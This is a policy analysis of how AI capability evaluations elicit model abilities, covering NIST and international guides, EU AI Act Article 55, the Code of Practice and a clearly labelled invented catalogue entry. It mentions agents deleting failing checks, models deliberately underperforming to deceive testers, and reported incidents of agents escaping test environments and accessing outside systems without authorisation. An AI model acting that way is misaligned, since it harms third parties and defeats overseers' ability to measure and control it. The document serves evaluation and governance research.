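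The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft concerns tests that software grades automatically. Separate parts cover objectives and the choice of benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging. EU experts make the same distinction by putting new techniques in a separate chapter. On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of recent announcements included no final version.

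The newest of the five guides has the widest official backing. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the European Union and government institutes from nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The Network announced the guide, its first best-practice document, on 23 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It wrote the guide for outside testers and built on NIST's draft.

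### The Network's procedure

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the Network asks testers first to decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure, then to look for an existing test that measures it. A test on which every leading model scores near the top cannot distinguish between them, and a model may have seen a public test's questions during training.

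Testers should grade every model's answers in the same way, but the prompts may differ, because a prompt that suits one model and confuses another gives an unfair comparison of what each can do. The Network therefore treats elicitation as an experiment in which testers change one part of the procedure at a time and observe the effect. Testers should use separate data for the final result and record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones.

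Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort usually improves results and costs more, so testers should report the level with the score. They should also name the company that ran the model, since some providers run compressed versions or accept only shorter inputs, which may make the same model perform worse.

Testers must also document whether the model's safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. A test of what the public can get from a chatbot should normally leave the safeguards on, while a test of what criminals could do with a stolen copy should turn them off, because thieves could remove them. If testers try to get around the safeguards, they should record their methods and the results.

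Before the full run, the Network recommends small trial runs to catch errors. Testers should read transcripts, especially of failures, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions or refused to answer. They should also look for undeserved successes. An agent may find the answers online or delete the check it was failing.

### Splitting a 200-item test

The Network suggests an exploratory set of two to five items, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items and an evaluation set with 20–30%. No item may appear in more than one set. A test with 200 questions could be split like this:

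| Set | Items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 5 | Testers read the answers closely and look for obvious problems |
| Tuning | 145 (72.5%) | Testers compare prompts, reasoning effort and other settings |
| Evaluation | 50 (25%) | Testers run the chosen configuration and report the score |

Keeping the tuning and evaluation items separate prevents testers from mistaking luck for ability. Suppose they try twenty prompts on the 145 tuning items, and the model's real success rate is 60% with each one. If the twenty scores vary independently by chance, the best will typically be about 68%, and testers who reported it would overstate the model's ability by eight points. The expected score on the 50 evaluation items is still 60%, because those items did not influence the choice of prompt.

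The disadvantage is a small final test. If the model scores 60% on 50 items, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the real rate could plausibly lie between 46% and 74%, and testers could not show that the model is below a danger threshold of 70%. If they tuned on 45 items and kept 150 for the end, the margin would shrink to about 8 points, and a score of 60% would show that the model is below the threshold. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. A catalogue that copied the percentages without the footnote would give bad advice for many tests.

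If a result's margin of error includes the threshold, METR's rule is to either repeat the tasks until it no longer does, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating the tasks averages out chance differences between the model's attempts, but the 50 questions may still be unusually hard or easy.

The data split protects mainly against overestimating a model, but safety regulators worry more about under-elicitation. A developer who wanted a low score could separate the data perfectly and try only two poor prompts. The record of discarded settings is a better safeguard against this because it lets an outsider see how hard the developer tried, but only if the record is complete and the outsider can read it.

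### What the Network left out

The Network limited its document to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. The document does not explain how to build new tests, and it excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need expert judges, and tests of how a model tends to behave.

Leaving out agents matters most for elicitation. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers testers to NIST, METR and academic work for the design of scaffolds and the secure environments in which agents run. UK AISI measured its largest gains with agents that had big budgets. A catalogue based on the Network's document alone would therefore contain little guidance on agents, where weak testing has hidden the most capability.

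The document also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. Suppose 60 novices try a laboratory exercise with a model's help and 60 others try it with only an internet search. If 24 succeed with the model and 15 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points (40% minus 25%). Automated tests cannot measure this, because a novice may fail to get or use a right answer that the model can give. The Network refers testers to RAND's suggestions. Paskov, Wei and colleagues have since examined the methodological problems of these studies in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; SI stands for super intelligence) announced draft guidance on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

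Finally, the Network excludes the interpretation of results. Testers who follow its procedure can establish that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but not whether that score is dangerous. To decide that, somebody must judge which attackers might use the model, what else they would need and how much damage they could do. METR, whose protocol does cover this step, asks developers to raise the measured score to allow for elicitation methods that others may find later.

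Fine-tuning is also missing, though less obviously. METR and UK AISI's early post both include it among the methods, but the Network's advice on elicitation covers only prompts, settings and safeguards. That is understandable in a guide for outside testers, who may be unable to train a company's model further, but it would be a serious omission in a catalogue for developers, who can fine-tune their own models.

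### What is settled enough to list

The guides agree that testers should keep tuning data separate from final test data, repeat runs, report uncertainty, read failed transcripts and document settings. These rules come largely from statistics and ordinary machine learning and do not depend on the abilities of a particular model, so a catalogue could list them now with little risk that they will soon be outdated.

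Larger computing budgets are the elicitation method with the best evidence. An entry could follow the pattern of an EU reference document:

| Field | Possible entry for larger token budgets |
|---|---|
| Method | Raise the token limit in steps until the success rate stops rising |
| Measured effect | Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's hacking tasks only with 10 to 50 million tokens |
| Cost | About $10 per attempt on average at a limit of 50 million tokens (March 2026) |
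| Best suited to | Tasks in which an agent can check its own work |
| Little or no gain | HealthBench |

The first row gives a procedure because any fixed number of tokens would quickly become outdated. If a catalogue had made 2.5 million tokens the standard in 2025, tests that followed it would have missed much of what models could do a year later. OSPAR's mercury limit similarly stayed in force long after better plants had made it obsolete. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would set by checking whether more computing still lets a model complete harder tasks.

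Irregular has proposed comparing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of three budgets, and one succeeds at $5 per attempt, four at $10 and five at $40. The cost per success is $50, $25 and $80, so $10 is the most economical budget. UK AISI suggests that finding the budget with the lowest cost per success can help testers avoid overspending. That is sensible for a company buying AI services, but a safety test at $10 would miss the fifth success, and a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay $80 per success.

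Good prompts and scaffolds are harder to list. UK AISI reports that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a prompt that works well today may be useless for the next model. No guide gives the measured gain from each prompting technique, which compilers would need to fill in the second row of the table. For now, a catalogue could name families of techniques that testers must try, such as splitting a task into steps or having several copies of a model criticise each other, and leave the wording to the testers' skill.

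The right amount of elicitation also depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent, since they differ in technical ability, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Testers might use simple prompts copied from real novices to estimate what a novice could do with a public chatbot, but they would need tools, large budgets and fine-tuning to estimate what a well-resourced group could do. A catalogue could therefore define several levels of effort, but its compilers would have to justify which level suits which risk, and the guides offer only general advice on that.

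UK AISI's early post describes a different kind of level. Automated tests take a few days, a standard round with manual elicitation takes one to two weeks, and deep investigations with experts and possibly uplift studies take several weeks. Worrying results at one level trigger the next. This saves money, but a quick test with weak elicitation may miss a worrying ability and so not trigger the next level, which UK AISI lists as an open question. A model might also deliberately underperform during testing, in which case better prompts or larger budgets may not reveal its full ability.

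Testers also have no agreed way to tell when to stop. METR's question of whether another team could do better is a sensible test, but the people who did the work have an interest in answering no. A catalogue could turn the question into a procedure by giving a second team the model for two weeks. If the second team raised the score by more than the margin of error, the first team's elicitation would not count as adequate. This would be expensive, and the result would depend on the second team's skill and on whether it had the same access to the model, including permission to fine-tune it.

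## Which AI laws already require state-of-the-art elicitation?

The European Union has the clearest such duty. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and a code of practice from July 2025 explicitly applies the same standard to elicitation. No official document lists the methods that qualify, so each company must decide what the standard requires and defend its choice to the regulator. American state laws covering the same companies set no comparable minimum.

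### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Systemic risk comes with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. These providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.

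Article 55 requires evaluation protocols to be standardised and to reflect the state of the art, and these requirements can conflict. Testers need time to try out a protocol and agree on it, and by then better methods may exist. For example, if they had agreed in mid-2025 to cap an agent at 10 million tokens, UK AISI's results on larger budgets would have made the protocol outdated by March 2026. Article 55 does not settle which requirement takes priority.

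The article does not mention elicitation either. A company could argue that a state-of-the-art set of questions is enough, even if it makes little effort to draw out good answers. The argument is weak, because a test that fails to reveal a model's abilities does little to identify risks, but the wording does not rule it out.

### The legal weight of a code

A company can show that it complies with Article 55 in three ways. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. This gives the company a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator starts by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the company may rely on a code of practice. A company that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

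When the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues appeared in 2025, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for the duties in Article 55, so the Code became the main route to showing compliance. Its safety chapter covers these duties, and the chapter's opening objectives state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If a company followed every measure and the Commission later found that an inexpensive, well-known scaffold would have doubled the model's score, having signed the Code would not settle whether the company had complied.

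The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. If any of these three has a model that falls under Article 55, it has the same legal duty as the signatories but must demonstrate compliance in its own way.

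The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in 2025. Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by a formal act that gave it "general validity" throughout the EU, extending it to companies that had refused to sign. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, removed that power. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the Commission may still write binding common rules itself if it considers a code inadequate, subject to a vote by the member states.

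### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. The appendix lists adapting computing power and rate limits, building scaffolds, providing tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

It also sets two minimum conditions. First, the testers' elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do. If a company's risk scenario involves experienced criminals who would build a hacking scaffold and run it for days, a test with a bare prompt is not enough. Second, the test must match the way people are likely to use the model. A company that plans to sell the model as a coding agent must test it with equivalent tools. It must also consider tools that others already use with similar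 models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model.

The condition about attackers depends heavily on the company's own scenarios, because a company that considers only novices has less to match. For the separate duty to protect a model from theft, the drafters require companies to consider, at a minimum, a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They set no such minimum for elicitation. If the same group spent a tenth of its budget on computing, it could spend €100,000 on a single target. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each costs about $10,000 at UK AISI's average price, so the attackers could spend roughly ten times as much on one target as the testers spend on all 100 tasks.

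The Code also requires that evaluation teams have adequate computing budgets and enough engineers to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. The drafters consider at least 20 business days of evaluation appropriate for most risks and methods. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that covers uncertainties such as under-elicitation. The Code does not fix the size of this margin.

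The full requirements apply to the risk assessment that a company must complete before release and repeat after certain changes. During development, companies may use lighter tests that do not have to follow Appendix 3. They may also use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This is sensible for a model that fails even simple steps with every aid available, but a weak test may miss an ability that would have required a stronger test.

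### Which methods count as state of the art?

Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". On the German scale, best practice resembles the generally accepted rules of technology, and the state of the art is closer to the stricter steps. Many of the Code's other measures only have to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Elicitation must at least reach the state of the art, so a company cannot defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors test the same way.

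This standard is strict on paper, and it avoids a problem with best practice. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and if acceptance among them were enough, they could keep the standard low by all doing little. But the forefront is harder to identify than the majority view. Some of the best methods may be a rival company's trade secrets or a government institute's confidential tools, and a company can hardly be at fault for missing a method it could not have known about. If only public methods count, however, companies have a reason not to publish theirs, since publishing raises the standard for everyone, including themselves.

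The Code also leaves unclear whether companies must use the techniques that Appendix 3.2 names. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum required items, but the appendix introduces its techniques with "such as", so they are probably examples. A company that did no fine-tuning could argue that the appendix does not require it, and the regulator could answer that without it the company had not minimised the risk of under-elicitation. The Code does not settle such disputes, because it does not specify when fine-tuning is necessary, how many prompts testers should try or how large a token budget should be.

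The glossary is more concrete about general testing method. It suggests, among other things, large enough samples, separate training and test data, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of a model's outputs. The technical guides agree on much the same rules, but the Code gives those guides no special status for elicitation. When companies identify risks, they must take account of information from outside initiatives endorsed by the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The Code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which published its testing guide in July 2026 under a new name. Appendix 3.2 contains no similar provision.

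The drafters did list specific measures for protecting models from theft. Appendix 4 includes multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security and a review of access rights at least every six months. A company may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objective, and it must justify them to the AI Office. A list was easier to write for computer security, where practice is older and better documented, whereas elicitation was much less settled in July 2025.

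### Reasons and records

Without a list, the Code relies on companies to justify their choice of methods. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their reasons for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method if they rely on it to comply. They must be able to give these reasons to the AI Office on request, but they need not keep them in one place and may compile them when the request arrives. A company could therefore assemble its justification after a problem is discovered, when it has an incentive to make the original choice look careful. If the Code required companies to write down their reasons before the test, the record would be better evidence of what they knew at the time.

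Each signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model, without being asked, by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can allow a short delay. The report must describe how the company elicited the model, how it ran and scored the tests, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when the model is "fully elicited". It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

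Five samples can reliably reveal only gross failures. If a faulty tool had spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including a spoiled one, and 30 samples would have about a 96% chance. The AI Office can request more samples, so the small default matters less if its staff have time to read them.

A company must also update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined. One example in the Code is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation. A company that had judged a model safe in late 2025 after tests capped at 10 million tokens would have had to consider whether UK AISI's results undermined that judgement. For its most capable models, a company must normally supply an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities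 and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

Outsiders see much less of the report than the AI Office does. Companies publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore compare how different companies elicit their models, but researchers and rival companies cannot.

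### Access levels as a reading of the Code

The Code normally requires companies to involve outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the Code's terms for these evaluators' access more precise. They surveyed public sources (company reports, existing standards and research on openly available models) and sorted kinds of access into three levels, each matched to one of the Code's terms.

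| Level | Term in the Code | What evaluators can do with the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Query it before release, read its reasoning, and use versions with safeguards removed | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | State of the art | Also fine-tune it on their own data, change how it selects words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | At least 20 business days |
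| AL3 | More innovative | Also inspect and change its internal computations and design their own training objectives | More than 20 business days |

Each level also comes with more information about the model. At the second, for example, companies describe their own test methods in detail, and at the third they share full internal test reports and details of the training data.

Charnock and colleagues base the second level mostly on what at least one company has already done. By 2023, for instance, OpenAI had let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own datasets. They place full internal access in the third level because researchers have used it successfully on open models, but no outside evaluator has tried it on a closed one. This is a reasonable way to identify the forefront, but practice was often far behind even the first level. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude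 Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the Code suggests 20 business days.

There is a good case for a stricter reading of the Code than the one in the table. Charnock and colleagues treat the first level as the minimum for outside evaluations, but the Code requires those evaluations to follow all of Appendix 3, and so to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators who cannot fine-tune a model may be unable to meet that standard, however well they write their prompts. If so, best-practice access is not enough for a full assessment of a dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, that their levels rest on public information and that the levels will need to change as practice does. They conclude that the second level is clearly within reach for leading companies.

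### What eight developers disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* (2025) compares the public reports of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, found information on elicitation methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

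The three also differed in how much they disclosed. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described testing weapons-related knowledge with tools, prompts improved in response to failures, and versions of the model without refusal training. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentioned specialised training, scaffolds and prompting, but did not specify which evaluations used each technique. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro described scaffolds and repeated attempts, including 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests.

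Even the number of attempts varied. Anthropic reported results over five attempts for some virology questions, and OpenAI over twelve for hacking exercises. If one success is enough, a model with a 5% chance on each independent attempt has an expected score of about 23% with five attempts, 46% with twelve and 92% with fifty. A regulator comparing companies would need to know how many attempts each one used and why.

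The comparison measures disclosure, and a company may have elicited its model thoroughly without publishing anything about it. The five silent developers did not necessarily breach the Code. Only xAI among them appears on the Commission's list of signatories, and the Code requires a description of elicitation in the report to the AI Office, not in a public document. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The findings still show how little an outsider could learn about what counted as the state of the art in 2025.

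### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws rely more on companies' own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set a minimum standard for the tests.

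A company could therefore comply with California's law by promising little elicitation and doing only what it promised. If its framework said that it tests models with a few prompts and no fine-tuning, the main consequence in California would be public criticism, but a company that had signed the EU Code would breach Appendix 3.2. A company that promised thorough elicitation and then skipped it would be in a worse legal position in California. The California law's reference to industry consensus also resembles the Code's definition of best practice, which is the lower of the Code's two standards.

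New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, which could help show whether a company tested its models as it said it would. An auditor would still need an outside standard to judge whether the promised method was good.

The EU Code could influence American practice indirectly, because several of the largest American developers have signed it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations for these models worldwide. If signatories use the same elicitation everywhere, the Code's standard could become part of the consensus mentioned in California's law, though no state has committed itself to that outcome.

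### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Commission announcement reposted by Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

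The first enforcement steps concern AI agents that got out of control during tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In another incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these requests as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

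By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The inquiry may clarify how companies should contain their tests. Containment matters for elicitation because better tools and larger budgets make an agent more dangerous if it escapes. But the subjects Virkkunen listed do not include elicitation, and the Commission has not publicly decided which methods satisfy Appendix 3.2.

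Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the two incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a broad reading, this exclusion would let a company test an unreleased model as badly or as recklessly as it liked. Article 55 counts against that reading because it requires providers to address risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Even if the exclusion covers a test when it takes place, a company that later releases the model needs an adequate evaluation to comply. The exclusion matters most for a powerful model that a company uses only internally, since no release would then trigger the duty to evaluate it.

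The Code itself has not changed, and in September 2026 the European Commission still offered the July 2025 chapters for download. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the review of codes "as appropriate", especially in light of emerging standards, but sets no date. Reviews are expected at least every two years, which would put the first one no later than mid-2027. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It could agree on an interpretation of "state of the art" sooner than the Code could be formally revised, but its members include the companies that would have to meet the standard.

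## Could an elicitation catalogue do what the pollution documents do?

EU law already obliges companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation, but each company decides for itself which methods qualify. An official catalogue could settle that question. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) come closest to proposing one in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They point out that the AI Act and the Code of Practice leave open how to identify state-of-the-art measures, how to settle competing claims and when to change what regulators expect. They argue that acceptance by the companies is not enough, and that scholars, civil society groups and independent experts must help establish what counts as state of the art.

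A measure would have to pass three tests: companies can adopt it, its effectiveness justifies its burden, and outsiders can check the claims made for it. Pollution law has similar tests of feasibility and cost. Outside checking matters more for AI, because a company can praise its own method in a report whose results nobody else can reproduce. The Future Society's summary under the same title (2026) adds that the AI Office should keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Anyone could submit evidence, and the AI Office would decide which measures qualify, with help where necessary from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The process would include no vote by national governments like the one that makes BAT conclusions binding.

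Other proposals contain parts of this idea. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers begin with broad principles under close oversight and move towards specific rules as regulators learn. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a US regulator set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks on a fixed cycle. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that AI policymakers borrow adaptive management from climate and environmental policy. Researchers have also compiled reference lists. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) collects measures for general-purpose models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, who wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*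 (2026), maintain an online repository of unsolved problems.

None of these proposals sets out a catalogue specifically for elicitation. The comparison, sample entry and judgements that follow are original analysis that builds on them.

### The schemes side by side

| Feature | OSPAR | Stockholm Convention | EU industrial emissions | Paris Agreement | Possible AI catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
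| Duty | Governments ensure that polluters apply BAT and BEP | Governments require BAT at certain new plants | Authorities set permit limits based on BAT | Governments make pledges and review progress together | Companies use at least state-of-the-art elicitation |
| Benchmark | Common measures and general criteria | Guidelines on BAT and BEP | BAT conclusions with emission ranges | Best available science, in practice IPCC reports | Listed test procedures |
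| Maintaining body | OSPAR Commission, with volunteer lead countries | Nominated experts and the parties' Conference | Permanent bureau, expert groups and a vote by governments | IPCC, a separate UN body | AI Office, with permanent staff |
| Trigger for updating | Periodic reviews | Expert meetings at least every two years | Eight-year target | IPCC's own cycle of five to seven years | Expiry after six months, or earlier evidence of a better method |
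| Legal force | Decisions bind the parties that accept them | Governments should consider the guidelines | Permits must follow the conclusions | Science informs pledges that nobody can reject | Companies that follow an entry presumably comply |
| Permitted exceptions | Governments can decline a decision | Governments can choose other techniques | Derogations, and unlisted techniques that protect as well | Each state chooses its own contribution | Methods that work at least as well |

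The EU would not need a new duty for this, because Appendix 3.2 of the Code already contains one. The AI Office could publish the catalogue as guidance on how it reads that appendix. Following an entry would create a presumption of compliance, like the one for German gas installations, and the AI Office could rebut it by showing that the company knew of a clearly better method. BAT conclusions bind more firmly, but if a binding catalogue entry contained a mistake, every company would have to repeat it.

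A presumption also avoids circularity. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the phrase "state of the art" as vague to the point of being circular, since it is unclear whether standards must match the best technical practice or determine what it is. If the catalogue is only presumed to reflect the state of the art, a better method elsewhere can count as evidence that it is out of date, which would be impossible if the catalogue defined the state of the art.

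A catalogue entry would resemble best environmental practice (BEP) more than a BAT conclusion. Emission ranges work for a pipe or a chimney because an inspector can measure what comes out. Testers have no equivalent way to measure the ability they missed, so an entry has to describe a combination of measures, as BEP does. OSPAR's rule that governments must redefine BEP when the results are unacceptable would suit a catalogue too.

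### Who would keep it current?

The AI Office has the best view of current practice, since every signatory of the Code must describe to it how it elicited its models. It could also draw on the Joint Research Centre, whose bureau in Seville coordinates the pollution documents. The preamble to the scientific panel's rules provides for a secretariat shared by the two bodies. But at least four fifths of the panel should be nationals of EU states or of their partners in the European Economic Area. That leaves few places for experts from Britain and the United States, where UK AISI and METR developed much of the published practice on elicitation.

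The Commission's record on updating AI rules is not encouraging. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Soder and Prović (2025) report in *From Code to Compliance* that this threshold already covered about 33 models in July 2025, more than the drafters of the Code had intended. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2026 that experts and governments had urged the Commission to raise the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Maintaining a catalogue of methods would be much harder than changing one number. The Commission also calls its thinking on regulating AI agents preliminary, and a catalogue would be most useful for agents.

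The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has more of the technical knowledge. Its members run tests, and in 2026 they agreed on a common guide. But the Network has no power over companies, its ten members have to agree with each other, and they have so far left the design of agent tests to other organisations. As the EU is a member, the AI Office could help draft a text and then adopt it, as the Paris Agreement's parties adopt IPCC methods for counting emissions. Adoption would need a fixed deadline, given how long those parties have taken over new methane values.

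NIST has experience with texts that change. It calls its 2023 AI risk framework a "living document", as *Lessons from complexity theory* notes, but companies follow it voluntarily. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose mission, Soder and Prović point out, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". It would be odd for the EU to let such an institution decide what European law requires, even if NIST's technical advice is excellent.

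A European standards body could offer companies the strongest legal protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the first batch of AI standards covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the Commission may request others. But Soder and Prović warn that standardisation can take years and that participation fees can exclude smaller groups. Standards can also lack detail. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the relevant standard on accuracy gives general metrics and methods but no figure for how accurate a system must be. A standard might also rest on a weaker definition of the state of the art. In its draft request for AI standards, the Commission wrote that the state of the art does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage, whereas the Code places the state of the art at the forefront, beyond best practice.

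The most workable arrangement would give the AI Office the final say and a budget for permanent staff, and let the Network's members draft and test entries. Settled rules, such as keeping tuning data apart from test data, could move into a formal standard later. Soder and Prović report that independent experts wrote the whole Code in eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants and four rounds of comment. That was fast for such a text but much too slow for updating individual entries, so the AI Office would need authority to change an entry without reopening the Code.

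### An invented entry for long software tasks

The following entry and its numbers are invented for illustration. It covers tests of whether an AI agent can finish programming work that would take a skilled person one to five working days. ARI's proposal, like several companies' frameworks, treats the automation of AI research as a risk to be tested, and much of that research consists of long software tasks.

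| Field | Invented entry, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Minimum budget | Start at 20 million tokens per attempt and keep doubling until two doublings in a row solve no new tuning task |
| Attempts | At least five per final task, reporting both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once |
| Tools | A command line, code search, the ability to run tests, and any stronger scaffold that the company uses or sells |
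| Test split | 50 tasks for tuning and 100 for the final score, with no overlap and no task published |
| Records | Model and code versions, every setting tried, reasons for the final choice, cost per attempt and full transcripts |
| Review date | Six months after publication, when the entry expires unless the AI Office renews it |
| Equal or better | Another method is acceptable if it solves at least as many tuning tasks as the listed one |

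The first row sets a minimum of 20 million tokens, but the doubling rule determines the final budget, so the entry would still be useful if the next generation of agents could work productively for much longer. The records follow the advice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which recommends keeping complete logs because an average score alone cannot show what went wrong. The network also mentions preregistration, in which testers write down their plan before they start. A catalogue could require this for the "equal or better" row, so a company has to make its case before it sees the final score.

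That row copies the EU rule that a factory may use an unlisted technique if it protects the environment at least as well. A company would have to run both methods on the 50 tuning tasks, which adds cost, and chance could still affect the results. If the listed method solves 20 tasks and the company's own solves 21, the difference is very weak evidence that the company's method is better. The AI Office could accept a near tie from a company that hands over all its transcripts and examine the results more closely if a company does not.

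Now suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 30% of such tasks. The results below are made up.

| | Company's own choice | Following the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per attempt | 2 million | 80 million |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 |
| Tools | Text editor | Command line, code search and test runner |
| Final tasks solved at least once | 12 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
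| 95% margin of error | 6 to 18% | 36 to 56% |
| Safeguards needed under the company's promise? | No | Yes |

The company can truthfully report 12%, and without a catalogue the AI Office would have to argue from scratch that the test was too weak. With the entry, it can point to four departures: the budget, the attempts, the tools and the missing evidence that the company's method was as good. The company might answer that the five attempts alone inflated the score. The records would settle this. If single attempts at the larger budget succeeded 31% of the time on average, the model reached the threshold even without repeated tries. Five independent attempts at that rate would have solved about 84% of the tasks, so the actual score of 46% suggests that the model kept failing the same hard tasks.

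A high score supports stronger conclusions than a low one. If the model solves 46 tasks and the transcripts show no cheating, it can solve them. If it had solved only 20, the regulator could conclude that a specified, reasonable effort did not bring it to 30%, but a better scaffold might. Neither score measures how much harm the model could cause.

Cost would not be a convincing reason to skip the test. Even at $100 per attempt, ten times the average in UK AISI's hacking tests, the final run of 500 attempts would cost $50,000. ARI's proposal would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, so the run would cost each of them at most 0.05% of its annual training spending. Building 150 realistic tasks and keeping them secret would probably cost more, but a public body could split that expense among all the companies.

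### No meter for missed ability

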